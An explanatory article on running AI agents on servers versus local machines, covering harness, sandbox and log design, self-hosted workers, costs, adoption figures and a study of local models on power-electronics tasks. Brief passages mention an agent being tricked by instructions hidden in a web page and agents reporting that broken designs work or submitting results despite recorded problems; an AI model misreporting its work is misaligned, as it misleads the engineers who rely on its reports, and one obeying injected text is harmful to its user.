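# AI agents on servers instead of local machines: data, oversight and European sovereignty

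## What does it mean for an AI agent to run on a server?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other services, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The coding agents that spread in 2025 mostly ran on the developer's own computer. During 2026 many agents moved to servers, which may belong to the AI company that makes the model, a cloud provider or the organisation that uses the agent.

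An AI agent has several parts, which can run in different places and belong to different organisations, so "runs on a server" is imprecise unless one specifies which parts. A company can keep its code on its own machines while the program that steers the agent runs in someone else's data centre. An agent that a developer describes as running on their laptop may still send every prompt over the internet.

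### The loop and its parts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opened Claude to developers in 2023, its service returned one reply to each request, and the developer's own software determined what happened next. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives summarising a document and classifying a support ticket as jobs that can be done this way. Fixing a bug takes more than one exchange, because the model needs the error message, then the contents of the relevant file, then some sign of whether its change worked, and none of that is in the first prompt. Developers therefore wrote a loop around the model. The loop prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model answers without requesting another action.

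Engineers call the program that runs this loop the harness. The model never executes anything. Its output can include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, such as the command line, and supplies its input, such as the command that starts a set of tests. The harness reads the request, passes it to something that can execute it, and adds the result to the next prompt. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. A long task will exceed this limit, so the harness has to leave out or summarise some of the text.

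Some tools work on files and commands. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists built-in tools for running shell commands, reading, editing and searching files, and fetching web pages. Other tools connect to outside services such as a ticketing system or a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Commands and file edits need a computer to run on. Because nobody can fully predict which commands a model will issue, developers often give it an isolated computer, called a sandbox. This can be a virtual machine or a container, which is a walled-off set of files and processes on a machine that may hold many other containers. The agent also needs credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) to reach anything protected. A session log stores the record of what happened in one run.

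That leaves inference, which means running the model to produce its next output. It needs specialised chips and usually happens in a data centre. It is also a separate choice from the harness, as Cursor shows. SpaceX bought Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in August 2026 and later renamed it Grok Build. The product keeps its agent harness, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 30 November 2026). *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reports that this harness now also drives SpaceX's terminal tool, which accepts models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A customer who picks this harness still has to choose whose model processes the prompts and where it runs.

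### Local or hosted, part by part

When a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a terminal or code editor, the harness and tools always run on the developer's own computer, as Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* confirms. Inference runs on remote servers. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes how the two connect in the Agent SDK, a kit for building one's own agents with the same machinery as Claude Code. A process on the local machine manages the command line, the working directory and the session files on disk. Whenever it needs the model, it makes an encrypted call to Anthropic's servers or to a cloud company that offers the same models. Those calls have to carry the relevant part of the conversation, including any code the tools have read, because the model has nothing else to work from.

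Most local agents already send prompts to an outside company, because the leading models are not available for download. Moving the harness to a server changes who runs the loop, where the commands execute and who holds the log.

A local agent's harness and tools run on the user's own device, wherever inference happens. A hosted agent's harness runs on a server. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the hosted service, and the operator is the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. Most agents on offer use one of five layouts. The table lists who runs each part in each layout.

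| Layout | Inference | Harness | Sandbox or other place where tools run | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local, with an open-weight model | User's device | User's device | User's device | User's device |
| Local agent with remote inference | Provider | User's device | User's device | User's device |
| Hosted harness with a self-hosted sandbox | Provider | Provider | Operator, or a sandbox company it hires | Provider |
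| Fully hosted by the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Whole stack on the operator's own servers | Operator, if it runs an open-weight model; otherwise a provider | Operator | Operator | Operator |

In the self-hosted sandbox row, the "operator" may have another company run the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* names Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as firms that will do this for a customer, so the customer, the company running the model and the company running the code can be three different organisations. In the bottom row, "whole stack" is accurate only if the operator also runs the model. Several products sold for use on a customer's own servers run everything there except inference.

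Even the fully local layout connects to the internet if one of the tools needs it. For example, an agent that searches the web sends its search terms to an outside server.

### One repair in three layouts

Suppose a company keeps its billing software in a private code repository, and after a change one test fails because an invoice total comes out a cent too low. A developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent does much the same work in every layout. It runs the test, reads the failure message, searches for the function that adds up the invoice, opens the file, corrects the rounding, runs the tests again and submits the change.

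With a local agent and remote inference, the harness on the developer's laptop sends the provider the instruction, a description of the available tools and any standing notes about the project. The model replies with a tool call to run the test. The harness runs the test in the developer's copy of the repository, with the developer's compilers and, unless someone has set limits, the developer's access to the company's systems. It sends the failure message with the next request, and later the text of the rounding function. The provider receives only the parts of the code that the tools read. The edit appears in the developer's working copy immediately. The loop stops if the laptop goes to sleep. The session transcript is stored on the laptop's disk.

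When the agent is fully hosted, the same job can start from a phone, or from an automatic trigger when the test first fails. The provider's service creates a sandbox and copies the repository into it. At Anthropic, each session gets a fresh Linux container, according to the company's *Cloud environment setup*. For as long as the sandbox exists, the whole repository is on the provider's infrastructure, including files that the agent never opens. If the test needs an internal database that accepts connections only from inside the company, it may now fail because the container can't reach the database. The developer's laptop can stay shut throughout. When the work is done, the developer gets a proposed change to review, and the provider keeps the log.

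With a hosted harness and a self-hosted sandbox, the loop runs at the provider, but each tool call runs on a machine in the company's network. The test can therefore connect to the internal database. The company has to put the repository on that machine itself because, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the service rejects a session that tries to attach a GitHub repository to a self-hosted environment. The repository as a whole stays inside the company, but the failure message and the rounding function still go to the provider because the harness needs them for the next prompt.

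In all three layouts, the provider's model reads the same few dozen lines of billing code. Moving the sandbox therefore doesn't help a company that only worries about an outside model seeing those lines, but it helps a lot if the company worries about the other ten thousand files or about which network the commands run in.

### How Anthropic took the agent apart

The self-hosted sandbox works only if the harness can operate a sandbox that is somewhere else, which early hosted agents often couldn't do. Anthropic has described how it solved this problem, and its account also explains how a hosted agent can keep working when the machine it runs on fails.

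Claude Managed Agents, which launched in public beta in April 2026, is a set of programming interfaces for building agents that Anthropic hosts. The price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, is the ordinary charge for model use plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is actively running. A customer first defines an agent, which here means a configuration consisting of a model, a prompt, a set of tools and the limits on them. The customer also defines an environment, which specifies the sandbox, its network rules and its installed software. Starting a session runs the agent in that environment. The customer's application and the agent then exchange events, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and a further message can redirect or interrupt the agent while it is working.

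Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post of 8 April 2026, begins with a design that failed. The engineers first put the harness, sandbox and session log into one container. This let the harness edit files with direct calls to the operating system, and nobody had to design connections between separate services. But if the container failed, the session was lost. Each container had become what engineers sometimes call a pet, a server that somebody tends by hand and can't do without, as opposed to cattle, which are interchangeable.

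It was also hard to find out why a container had stopped responding. The engineers could see a running session only through the stream of events it produced, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked identical. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held a customer's data. The team writes that in practice it could not debug the system.

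The one-container design was also based on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in the container. Customers who wanted an agent to work on resources in their own private cloud network had to either connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Any code the model wrote also ran in the same container as the credentials, which is a security problem.

Anthropic's solution was to split the harness, sandbox and session log into three separate services, each of which can fail or change without affecting the others. The engineers compare this to an operating system, where a program uses the same `read()` command whether a file is on a disk from the 1970s or a modern solid-state drive. They wanted the calls between the parts of an agent to be as lasting, partly because harnesses become outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as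 it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary. If harnesses need replacing that often, the other parts of the agent shouldn't depend on how a particular harness works.

A handful of calls hold the separated parts together:

- `execute(name, input)` runs a tool. The harness supplies the tool's name and its input, and gets back a string of text. It uses the same call for a sandbox as for any other tool.
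- `provision({resources})` builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe.
- `emitEvent(id, event)` writes an event to the session log. The harness does this throughout the run.
- `getSession(id)` fetches the log of a session.
- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for a session that already exists.

If the sandbox in the billing test example crashes partway through the tests, the harness keeps running because it is outside the sandbox. It receives an error from `execute` and passes it to the model as the result of the tool call, just as it would a failing test. If the model tries again, `provision` can supply a new container, and the work continues.

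If the harness crashes in the one-container design, the session could end. In the separated design, the harness writes each event to a log outside itself, so nothing needs to be recovered from the crashed harness. The service starts a new harness with `wake`. The new harness reads the history with `getSession` and continues from the last recorded event, though the developer waiting for the repair might notice a pause.

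Anthropic's post doesn't explain what happens to unfinished work when a sandbox fails, or to a tool call that is under way when the harness fails. A recipe can rebuild the sandbox's starting state but not a correction that existed only in the lost container, so the agent would have to make the correction again or the service would need a saved copy. By June, Anthropic was saving a checkpoint of the container whenever a session went idle, which helps with pauses, but it is less clear that it helps with a crash in the middle of a command. If the harness fails during a tool call, the command may finish without its result reaching the log, and a new harness that resumes from the last event could run it again. Running a test twice is harmless, but repeating a payment or an email would matter, so an operator who gives an agent such tools would want to know how the service handles this.

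The log also helps with the limited context window. When a session grows too long, a harness commonly replaces old messages with a summary or deletes old tool results. Nobody can be sure in advance which details a later step will need, so this can remove something important, and the loss is permanent if the harness kept the only copy. In Managed Agents, the full history stays in the log whatever the harness drops from the prompt, so the log can be much longer than the model's current prompt. The harness can call `getEvents()` to fetch any stretch of the log, such as the few events just before a particular edit.

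### Faster starts

Separation also let the model start responding sooner. In the one-container design, the model could not run until the container had copied the repository, started its processes and fetched pending events from Anthropic's servers, even if the user's question needed no tools. After the change, the harness could call the model as soon as it had read the pending events from the log.

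Engineers measure this wait as time to first token, the delay between accepting a job and producing the first token of the reply (a short chunk of text, often part of a word). Anthropic found that the median fell by roughly 60% and that the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. The post gives no absolute times, but a median of five seconds, for example, would have fallen to two, and a 95th percentile of thirty seconds to less than three. The slowest sessions presumably gained most because they had large repositories to copy or containers that were slow to start.

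The figures compare Anthropic's new design with its old one. They don't compare a hosted agent with a local one, which has no container to wait for if it works directly on the user's files. They also don't measure how long a whole task takes, and an agent that has to run the billing test still needs a sandbox first. Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on when that sandbox starts. In the April post, the harness requests one only when a tool call needs it, but in the June article the environment starts up while the model is already working. In both versions, the model no longer has to wait for the sandbox before it starts its reply.

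### Reaching into a private network

Because `execute` takes a name and some text and returns text, the harness needs no information about the machine at the other end. That machine could be a container in the next rack or a server in a customer's basement. In May 2026 Anthropic used this to offer self-hosted sandboxes.

Company firewalls typically block connections that start outside and let through many that start inside. Few security teams want to make an exception for an AI provider's servers, so the company's machine makes the connection. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps a queue of sessions for the environment. The company runs a worker, a small program that serves that queue and needs only outbound HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. When someone starts a session, Anthropic places it in the queue. The worker claims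 it and downloads any stored memory and the agent's skills, packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. The model then requests tool calls on Anthropic's side, and the worker runs each one locally and posts back the result. If no worker is connected, the session waits in the queue instead of failing. A company can leave a worker running all the time or have a notification start one when there is work.

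A second kind of connection gives agents access to a company's internal tools without moving the sandbox. Companies often put an MCP server in front of an internal database or ticketing system so that agents can query it. With an MCP tunnel, the company installs a small gateway that opens a single outbound connection to Anthropic, and an agent's requests reach the private MCP server through it. Anthropic introduced tunnels together with self-hosted sandboxes, but as a more limited preview, and a customer can use either without the other. A fully hosted agent could look up the invoice complaint in the company's ticketing system through a tunnel while its code runs in Anthropic's cloud. But a test that opens its own direct connection to the billing database can't use the tunnel, so it has to run where the database is.

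Cursor built something very similar. By default, each of its cloud agents gets a dedicated virtual machine in Cursor's cloud. *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* (Pertschuk, September 2026), published before the change of name, describes an alternative called Self-Hosted Machines. A company installs Cursor's command-line program on a machine and starts a worker, which opens a long-lived outbound HTTPS connection to Cursor. The machine holds the working copy of the repository, edits the files and runs the commands. The harness stays in Cursor's cloud, where it handles planning and inference. It sends tool calls to the worker and uses the results in the next round. A single developer can connect a laptop or virtual machine to a personal account, and a company can set up a pool of workers that grows and shrinks with demand.

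OpenAI also has this split. In April, it added local execution to its kit for building agents, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*.

Anthropic and Cursor both stress that they never open a connection into the customer's network. This is true, and it means the company has no new entry point to defend. But once the worker has opened a connection from inside, a harness on someone else's server sends it commands to run within the company's network. How much harm a bad command could do depends on what the sandbox can reach and what limits the operator has set there.

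### Taking the harness in-house

Some operators want to run the loop itself on their own servers. They can do so with the Agent SDK, which allowed this before Managed Agents existed. The operator's application starts one long-lived process for each session. That process contains the harness and works directly on the files around it, usually inside one container. This is close to the design that Anthropic gave up for its hosted service, and it has the same weakness. By default, the transcripts, the agent's memory files and its work in progress are all stored on the container's disk, and Anthropic warns that none of them survive a restart or a move to another machine.

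An operator can have the SDK copy transcripts to a database or other durable storage. The copying is best-effort, so if a batch of records doesn't get through, the SDK drops it and reports an error while the agent keeps running. An operator that relies on those transcripts as its record of what the agent did has to watch for these errors. Operators also have to work out how many agents a server can hold. Anthropic's rule is to subtract overhead from the server's memory and divide the result by one session's peak memory use. A server with 64 gigabytes of memory and 4 gigabytes of overhead would hold 30 agents if each one peaked at 2 gigabytes.

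Claude Code has a hybrid version that doesn't exactly fit any of the five layouts. In what Anthropic calls a self-hosted environment, the operator runs programs called runners. A runner claims a session from Anthropic's queue, copies the repository from the company's git server and starts a Claude Code process on the operator's own machine. The harness therefore runs inside the company, unlike with Cursor's Self-Hosted Machines. The queue, the stored transcript and, by default, inference stay with Anthropic. Crashes are also handled differently, through a lease that the runner holds on its session while working and renews each time it contacts the queue. If the runner stops contacting the queue, the lease expires after about 60 seconds. Anthropic's servers then offer the session to another runner, which can take a few more minutes.

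On 12 November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta of a version of Managed Agents that customers run themselves. The customer hosts the harness, the sandboxes, the credentials and the session history, either in its own cloud account or on its own premises (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). To do this, it operates a server, a PostgreSQL database that holds the history, and the workers that run the tools (Pogorelec, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, 2026). The programming interface is the same as in the hosted service, so developers can build agents for either in the same way. Omnara, an open-source platform that customers can host on their own servers, is marketed as a replacement for both Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's equivalent.

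Even in the self-hosted version, Claude runs outside the customer's infrastructure. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes this in its subtitle, "the agent comes inside, the model doesn't". The customer chooses whether model requests go to Anthropic, to a cloud service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or to its own gateway. The gateway might also allow the use of other models. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the model in this version as coming from Anthropic or any provider the customer picks, whereas Anthropic's announcement covers only requests to Claude. If Cornelißen is right, a customer could run an open-weight model on its own hardware behind the gateway, which would keep inference inside its infrastructure too.

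## Why are agents moving to servers, and what keeps some on local machines?

Software developers kept working on their own machines long after most office work had moved to shared online documents. Lloyd, in *Get agents off your machine*, explains that they stayed because the cloud offered little they wanted, and a remote environment took a lot of work to set up and was less pleasant to use than a laptop. He thinks agents change this, and predicts that software development will move to the cloud in 2026. Lloyd works at Warp, which sells Oz, a product for running agents in the cloud, so he has an interest in being right. But most of his reasons are technical and easy to check.

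### Tasks that outlast the laptop

A local agent stops when its laptop goes to sleep, because the operating system suspends the harness. This was a small nuisance when agents worked for a few minutes with the user watching, but it is a bigger problem for a job that takes all evening.

Users are giving agents bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed how people used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, in the first half of 2026. It found a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who submitted at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours. This suggests that agents' runs are getting longer, though an agent may finish such a job much faster than a person would.

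A hosted agent keeps working when the user's computer is off. Sessions in Claude Managed Agents can run for hours and keep their results if the connection drops, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents*.

Servers also fail, and a long task gives them more time to do so. *Nexus* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research about its own platform for running agents, tested recovery by killing the worker process after the third step of a six-step agent task that added records to a store. Every run recovered and produced the correct final output, but without a journal of completed steps, each run added six records twice. The journal prevented duplicates and slowed a normal run by about 0.9 seconds.

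In a harder test, the researchers stopped the agent after an outside service had carried out a step but before the journal had recorded it. The journal alone could no longer prevent duplicate steps, which disappeared only when the outside service also recognised and ignored repeated requests. If the step were a payment, the payment service would need to do this, whoever hosted the agent.

An always-on computer at home or in the office also solves the problem of the laptop going to sleep. It seems to be enough for one person with one agent, although Lloyd writes that "a Mac Mini in your closet isn't going to cut it". His argument is stronger for people who run many agents.

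### Many agents at once

Most of a local agent's load on a laptop comes from its tools, since inference usually happens elsewhere. Warp's terminal app is a large program in Rust, which is demanding to compile, and Lloyd reports that two simultaneous builds strain the company's best MacBooks. Ten agents on one laptop would have to wait for one another to compile the program before testing their changes. On servers, each agent can have its own machine, and the operator can rent extra machines for just an afternoon.

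Johnston and colleagues found that each week, more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once. That is a lot of people, but it also means most users don't often run into this limit.

Agents running on the same machine can also interfere with each other. Two agents that edit the same copy of a repository can overwrite each other's changes, which developers can avoid by giving each agent a separate copy. A desktop is harder to share because it normally has one mouse pointer and one window in focus, so an agent that tests an application by clicking through it needs its own. A laptop can provide separate desktops by running several virtual machines, but they all share its memory and processor.

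Microsoft sells Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that run in its data centres and that people normally use through a remote connection. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, reported on 18 November that customers can now give an agent its own Cloud PC. This suits office software that has no programming interface, which an agent can operate only through the screen.

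Separate machines also make isolation easier. A local agent can reach whatever its user can unless someone restricts it, while a new container has access to almost nothing until someone adds what the task needs. If the agent breaks the container, the operator can delete it and start another. Developers can set up a container on a laptop too, but a hosted service does this by default.

### Starting without a person at the keyboard

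Many agents now start in response to events, such as a failed test, a customer complaint or a scheduled time. Services such as GitHub can report an event by sending a message to a web address. A laptop on a home or office network usually has no address that outside services can reach, and it may be asleep when the message comes. A server can receive the message at any time and start the agent.

According to Pertschuk, users can reach Cursor's cloud agents from Slack, GitHub, the issue tracker Linear or a phone. Anthropic added scheduled sessions to Managed Agents in June 2026. Sentry, whose software reports errors in other companies' programs, has connected its debugging agent to a Claude agent that writes and proposes a patch. An error that occurs overnight can therefore have a proposed fix by the time a developer starts work.

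Running agents on servers also makes them available to people who have never set up a programming environment. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built agents for its sales, marketing and finance staff, who use them through Slack and Microsoft Teams. A salesperson can message a hosted agent without installing anything.

A hosted environment gives a team one shared set-up, so a correction reaches everyone. If twenty developers each run an agent locally, they have twenty combinations of installed software, prompts and permissions, and an agent that works on one laptop may fail on the next. Lloyd adds that companies want to keep track of what their agents do, which is hard when the records are on personal machines. He also points out that agents have made the move easier, because they can write the tedious configuration files that a cloud environment needs.

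### What the provider gains

One reason providers prefer hosting is that harnesses go out of date as models change. When users install the harness themselves, some will run an old version with a new model. A provider that runs the harness can update it for everyone on the day it releases the model.

This is convenient for the operator but also risky. The Decoder notes Anthropic's warning that the behaviour of Managed Agents may change between releases. An agent that the operator has tested carefully may therefore work differently after an update the operator didn't request.

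Teams can also buy the runtime as a product. Before Managed Agents, a team that wanted to offer an agent to its customers had to build the containers, the permission system and the loop. Anthropic advertises that its service gets a team from prototype to production ten times faster, and cites customers' accounts as support. According to Anthropic, Sentry's integration took weeks instead of months, and Rakuten had each of its agents working within a week. Anthropic chose which accounts to publish, but buying a finished runtime is plausibly quicker than building one.

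When Managed Agents launched in April, it ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, which The Decoder called a possible limitation for companies that use several clouds. The self-hosted version announced in November reduces this dependence. Still, a company that has built its agents on one provider's interface and stores its session histories there will probably hesitate to leave, and it pays for the model use of each agent. That revenue is probably worth more to the provider than the small runtime fee.

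### What the runtime costs

At Anthropic's rate of $0.08 an hour, an agent that worked nonstop for a 30-day month (720 hours) would cost $57.60. Few agents would cost this much, because Anthropic's *Pricing* excludes idle time, such as waiting for the user's next message or for permission to use a tool. Anthropic bills by the millisecond, and only while the session's status is "running". An agent that answers questions in a chat channel and works for 40 minutes a day would cost about $1.60 a month. An hour spent running a slow set of tests presumably still counts, since the agent isn't waiting for a person.

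Model use costs much more than runtime. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 takes in 50,000 tokens and produces 15,000. The input costs $0.25, the output $0.375 and the runtime $0.08, so runtime is about 11% of the $0.705 total.

That example probably makes the runtime look more important than it usually is, because 50,000 input tokens is very little for an hour of work. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so the input grows quickly. Providers reduce the cost by caching the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charging less for it.

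*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes a more realistic case, in which an agent using an OpenAI model took 11 minutes to locate a fault on a power line. It used 1.33 million input tokens, 96% of them from the cache, and 7,200 output tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, those tokens would cost roughly 61 cents, excluding the small surcharge for storing text in the cache. Eleven minutes of runtime would cost about 1.5 cents. A Claude model would have used a different number of tokens, but it would have to use far fewer for runtime to be a significant share of the cost.

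Heavy users spend far more on models. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That would pay for 1,250 Managed Agents sessions running for 24 hours. OpenAI's researchers are extreme users and don't pay list prices for their own company's models, so their spending is a poor guide to an ordinary company's bill.

Anthropic also halves its token prices for large batches of requests that can wait, but not for Managed Agents. In Anthropic's example, the discount would save 31 cents, about four times the runtime charge. But an agent usually needs one reply before it can make its next request, so a long task would be very slow in batches. The missing discount matters mainly to companies with thousands of short jobs that aren't urgent, and they may not need an agent at all.

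### How far the move has gone

Product launches show only what companies hope to sell. Hosted coding agents such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules and the cloud version of Codex had already appeared in 2025. The 2026 launches made hosting available for more kinds of work, including office tasks on a Cloud PC and agents that a company builds for its own customers.

Cursor has published the most direct figure on use. Pertschuk wrote on 2 September 2026 that cloud agents create more than 60% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it is added to the program. The figure leaves out work that reviewers rejected, but it comes from the seller and describes the people who build the product, who are likely to use it more than anyone else. It also counts a one-line correction the same as a month's rewrite.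 Pertschuk adds that cloud agents do a growing share of the work at many of Cursor's largest customers, but gives no number.

The 60% figure also reflects only where the agent loop runs. A Cursor cloud agent can run its commands on a customer's own machine, so some of the code may never have left the company as a complete repository.

OpenAI's figures are larger but less useful for this question. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Johnston and colleagues also found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

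Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all the data in this research come from OpenAI. Its authors are OpenAI employees and two academics whom the company paid as contractors. Even if every number is right, the growth is in agent use overall, because Codex runs on users' own computers as well as in OpenAI's cloud and the totals don't separate the two. OpenAI measures the growth from the launch of a desktop app, so some of it was probably local.

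There is more survey evidence on what holds companies back. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,000 senior executives, 68% of whom found it challenging to meet requirements across different countries about where data are kept and who controls them. They also cite interviews at engineering firms, where security rules, regulation and old software limited the use of AI more than the models' abilities did. Neither source measures how many agents run on servers.

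Companies have begun to sell hosted agents for many kinds of work, and at least one software company does most of its own work with them. It is still unclear whether a small or large share of all agent work runs on servers.

### Why some agents stay local

OpenClaw, one of the most popular agents of 2026, runs on the user's own computer instead of a server. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released the open-source agent in November 2025 under another name. Users give it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can read files, run commands, control a browser and start tasks on a schedule. By early February 2026 more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub. A star is a kind of bookmark, so this measures interest but not how many people kept using it.

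Many owners run OpenClaw on a small desktop computer that they leave on at home, often the same Mac Mini that Lloyd dismisses. It responds to chat messages, works at night and keeps going when its owner's laptop is shut. Those are three of the main attractions of a hosted agent, and OpenClaw's users get them without one. (Some people do install it on a rented server, which makes it a hosted agent in the sense used here.)

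The main attraction of a local agent is that the user's documents are already on the disk and the browser is already signed in to email, the bank and the company's travel system. For a hosted agent, someone must upload the files and connect each service with a credential, and some services offer no way to connect. Websites may also ask for a code from the user's phone or block visitors with data-centre IP addresses. For an assistant that handles one person's affairs across many services, this setup could take longer than the tasks themselves.

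The same access makes a local agent dangerous. If it misunderstands an instruction, or if someone tricks it with a message hidden in a web page, it can do anything the signed-in user can. Buying a separate computer for it helps only if the owner doesn't sign in to all their accounts on it.

Some work needs particular hardware. Pertschuk's examples are graphics processors, Macs for building iPhone apps, and build systems that are hard to package for a cloud machine. A hosted harness can use such machines through a worker, so this is a reason to keep the tools local, but not necessarily the whole agent.

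Cost is a fairly weak argument for local agents. Running an agent locally avoids the hosting bill, which at Anthropic's rate is at most $58 a month for each continuous session, but tokens cost the same if inference is still remote. To avoid the token bill as well, the user has to run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

Confidentiality also depends on where the model runs, because a local agent with remote inference still sends the provider the text it reads. An organisation that can't send its designs to an outside company has to run the model itself. Until recently it was hard to say how much worse or slower an agent using such a model would be at real work.

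### A local model on engineering tasks

Li and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured this in November 2026 for power electronics, the field that designs circuits for converting electricity from one form to another. Engineers in this field build a model of a circuit, simulate it, compare the result with a specification, revise the model and repeat. An agent can run this loop by itself. Many firms would want to keep the agent on site because their designs are secret or subject to export controls, or because their simulator licence doesn't allow remote use.

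The researchers used the Codex command-line program as the harness. They ran open-weight models locally on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Their main model, Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it can run at a practical speed on this machine. They also connected the same harness and tools to an OpenAI cloud model, gpt-6.1-sol, and included some results from two earlier cloud models. The study therefore compares local inference with remote inference, with the harness and simulation tools under the researchers' control in both cases.

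The main set of tasks produced 2,017 valid runs. A separate program checked each result, where possible under operating conditions the agent had not seen. The agent's own assessment did not count, which matters because agents sometimes report that a broken design works.

The local model did well when it started from an existing design. It passed 73% of the runs in which it had to find and repair a fault, and 75% of those in which it had to complete one step in developing a converter. It mostly failed when it had to produce something new. It passed 7% of the runs in which it had to add a function to a working model, 8% of those in which it had one chance to choose a controller's settings, and 2% of those in which it had to build a converter from a written specification. The cloud models passed 84% to 100% of runs in most of the task groups they attempted. The exceptions were one-chance tuning,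 at 53%, and fault repair, at 67%, which only an earlier cloud model attempted.

Some of the failures had little to do with the model's knowledge of electronics. When the agent could see the simulated result of each proposed setting and try again, its tuning success rate rose from 8% to 54%. In the construction tasks, the harness stopped each run after 115,000 output tokens. In 26 of 48 runs, the agent reached this limit before writing anything and handed in the empty template it had started with. Doubling the limit made a large difference, as the table shows. The time and tokens include the failed attempts before each success.

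| Building a converter from a specification | Runs that passed | Time per solved task | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, limit of 115,000 tokens | 1 of 48 | About 70 hours | 5.4 million |
| Local model, limit of 230,000 tokens | About half | 5.2 hours | 400,000 |
| Cloud model, limit of 115,000 tokens | 12 of 12 | 23 minutes | 29,000 |

The failed attempts explain most of the cost. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability $p$, that a successful run uses energy $E_{\text{pass}}$, and that a failed run uses $E_{\text{fail}}$. If the operator repeats the task until it succeeds, the expected energy is

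$$E_{\text{solved}} = E_{\text{pass}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,E_{\text{fail}}$$

On average, an operator can expect one failed run before each success at $p = 1/2$, and 47 at $p = 1/48$. Failed construction runs used about 167 kilojoules each, so at $p = 1/48$ the formula gives roughly 8,000 kilojoules per solved task, close to the measured 8,357. The same formula works for time and tokens. It also shows why a model that uses little energy per run can still use a lot per success. Another open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, used the least energy per run but repaired only 8 of 111 faulty designs, so it used more than twice as much energy per success as Flash-Next.

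Even so, the electricity costs little. The device's graphics processor drew 33 to 38 watts while generating text, whatever the task, and 13 to 14 watts when idle. The worst case used 8,357 kilojoules, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 70 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A typical solved repair would cost less than one cent. These measurements exclude the rest of the computer and its purchase price, which would matter more. The main demand is on the engineer's time. The researchers found that their own labour was the largest burden, because they had to write and test an independent check for every new kind of task.

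A second set of 13 tasks involved studies of whole power networks, such as choosing protective equipment or finding the limits of stable operation. The cloud model solved all 13 on its first attempt. The local model solved nine on its first attempt and twelve on its second. Its first attempts took a median of 151 minutes, compared with 78 for the cloud model. In three of the four first-attempt failures, the agent recorded evidence of the problem in its report but submitted the result anyway, so an engineer who read the report could have caught them.

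These results reflect more than the effect of running a model on site, because the local and cloud setups used different models as well as different computers. The open-weight models that fit on a small device are weaker than the best closed ones. The researchers say that running Flash-Next on rented data-centre hardware would separate the two effects, but they didn't do this. The cloud model may also have had an advantage because its own maker wrote the harness. The DGX Spark was the smallest device on which the study was possible. A faster one would shorten the wait, but wouldn't by itself make a model that fails 47 times out of 48 reliable.

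If a firm has to keep its designs on site, a device that uses less power than an old light bulb can repair most faulty models overnight and carry out many network studies, provided that someone checks the answers. A firm that can use the cloud would get new designs built much faster there.

### The same agent in two places

The *Nexus* paper, dated September 2026, comes closer to testing the location of the harness by itself. The researchers ran the same agent on a system running OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers, and in a container on the cloud side of their platform. The agent's code, tools, and processor and memory limits were the same in both places, and it sent its prompts to the same remote model, the small open-weight Qwen3-8B.

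In the first experiment and its repetition, the agent completed all 32 runs, each with two calls to the model and some actions on a computer and an Android device. Neither the router version nor the cloud version was consistently faster. In the first experiment, the router version took an average of 21.6 seconds with a small input, and the cloud version took 24.1. With a larger input, the router version took 23.6 seconds and the cloud version 21.5. Most of the difference came from waiting for the model. With that wait subtracted, the average times differed by less than 0.6 seconds in every comparison, and which version was faster varied.

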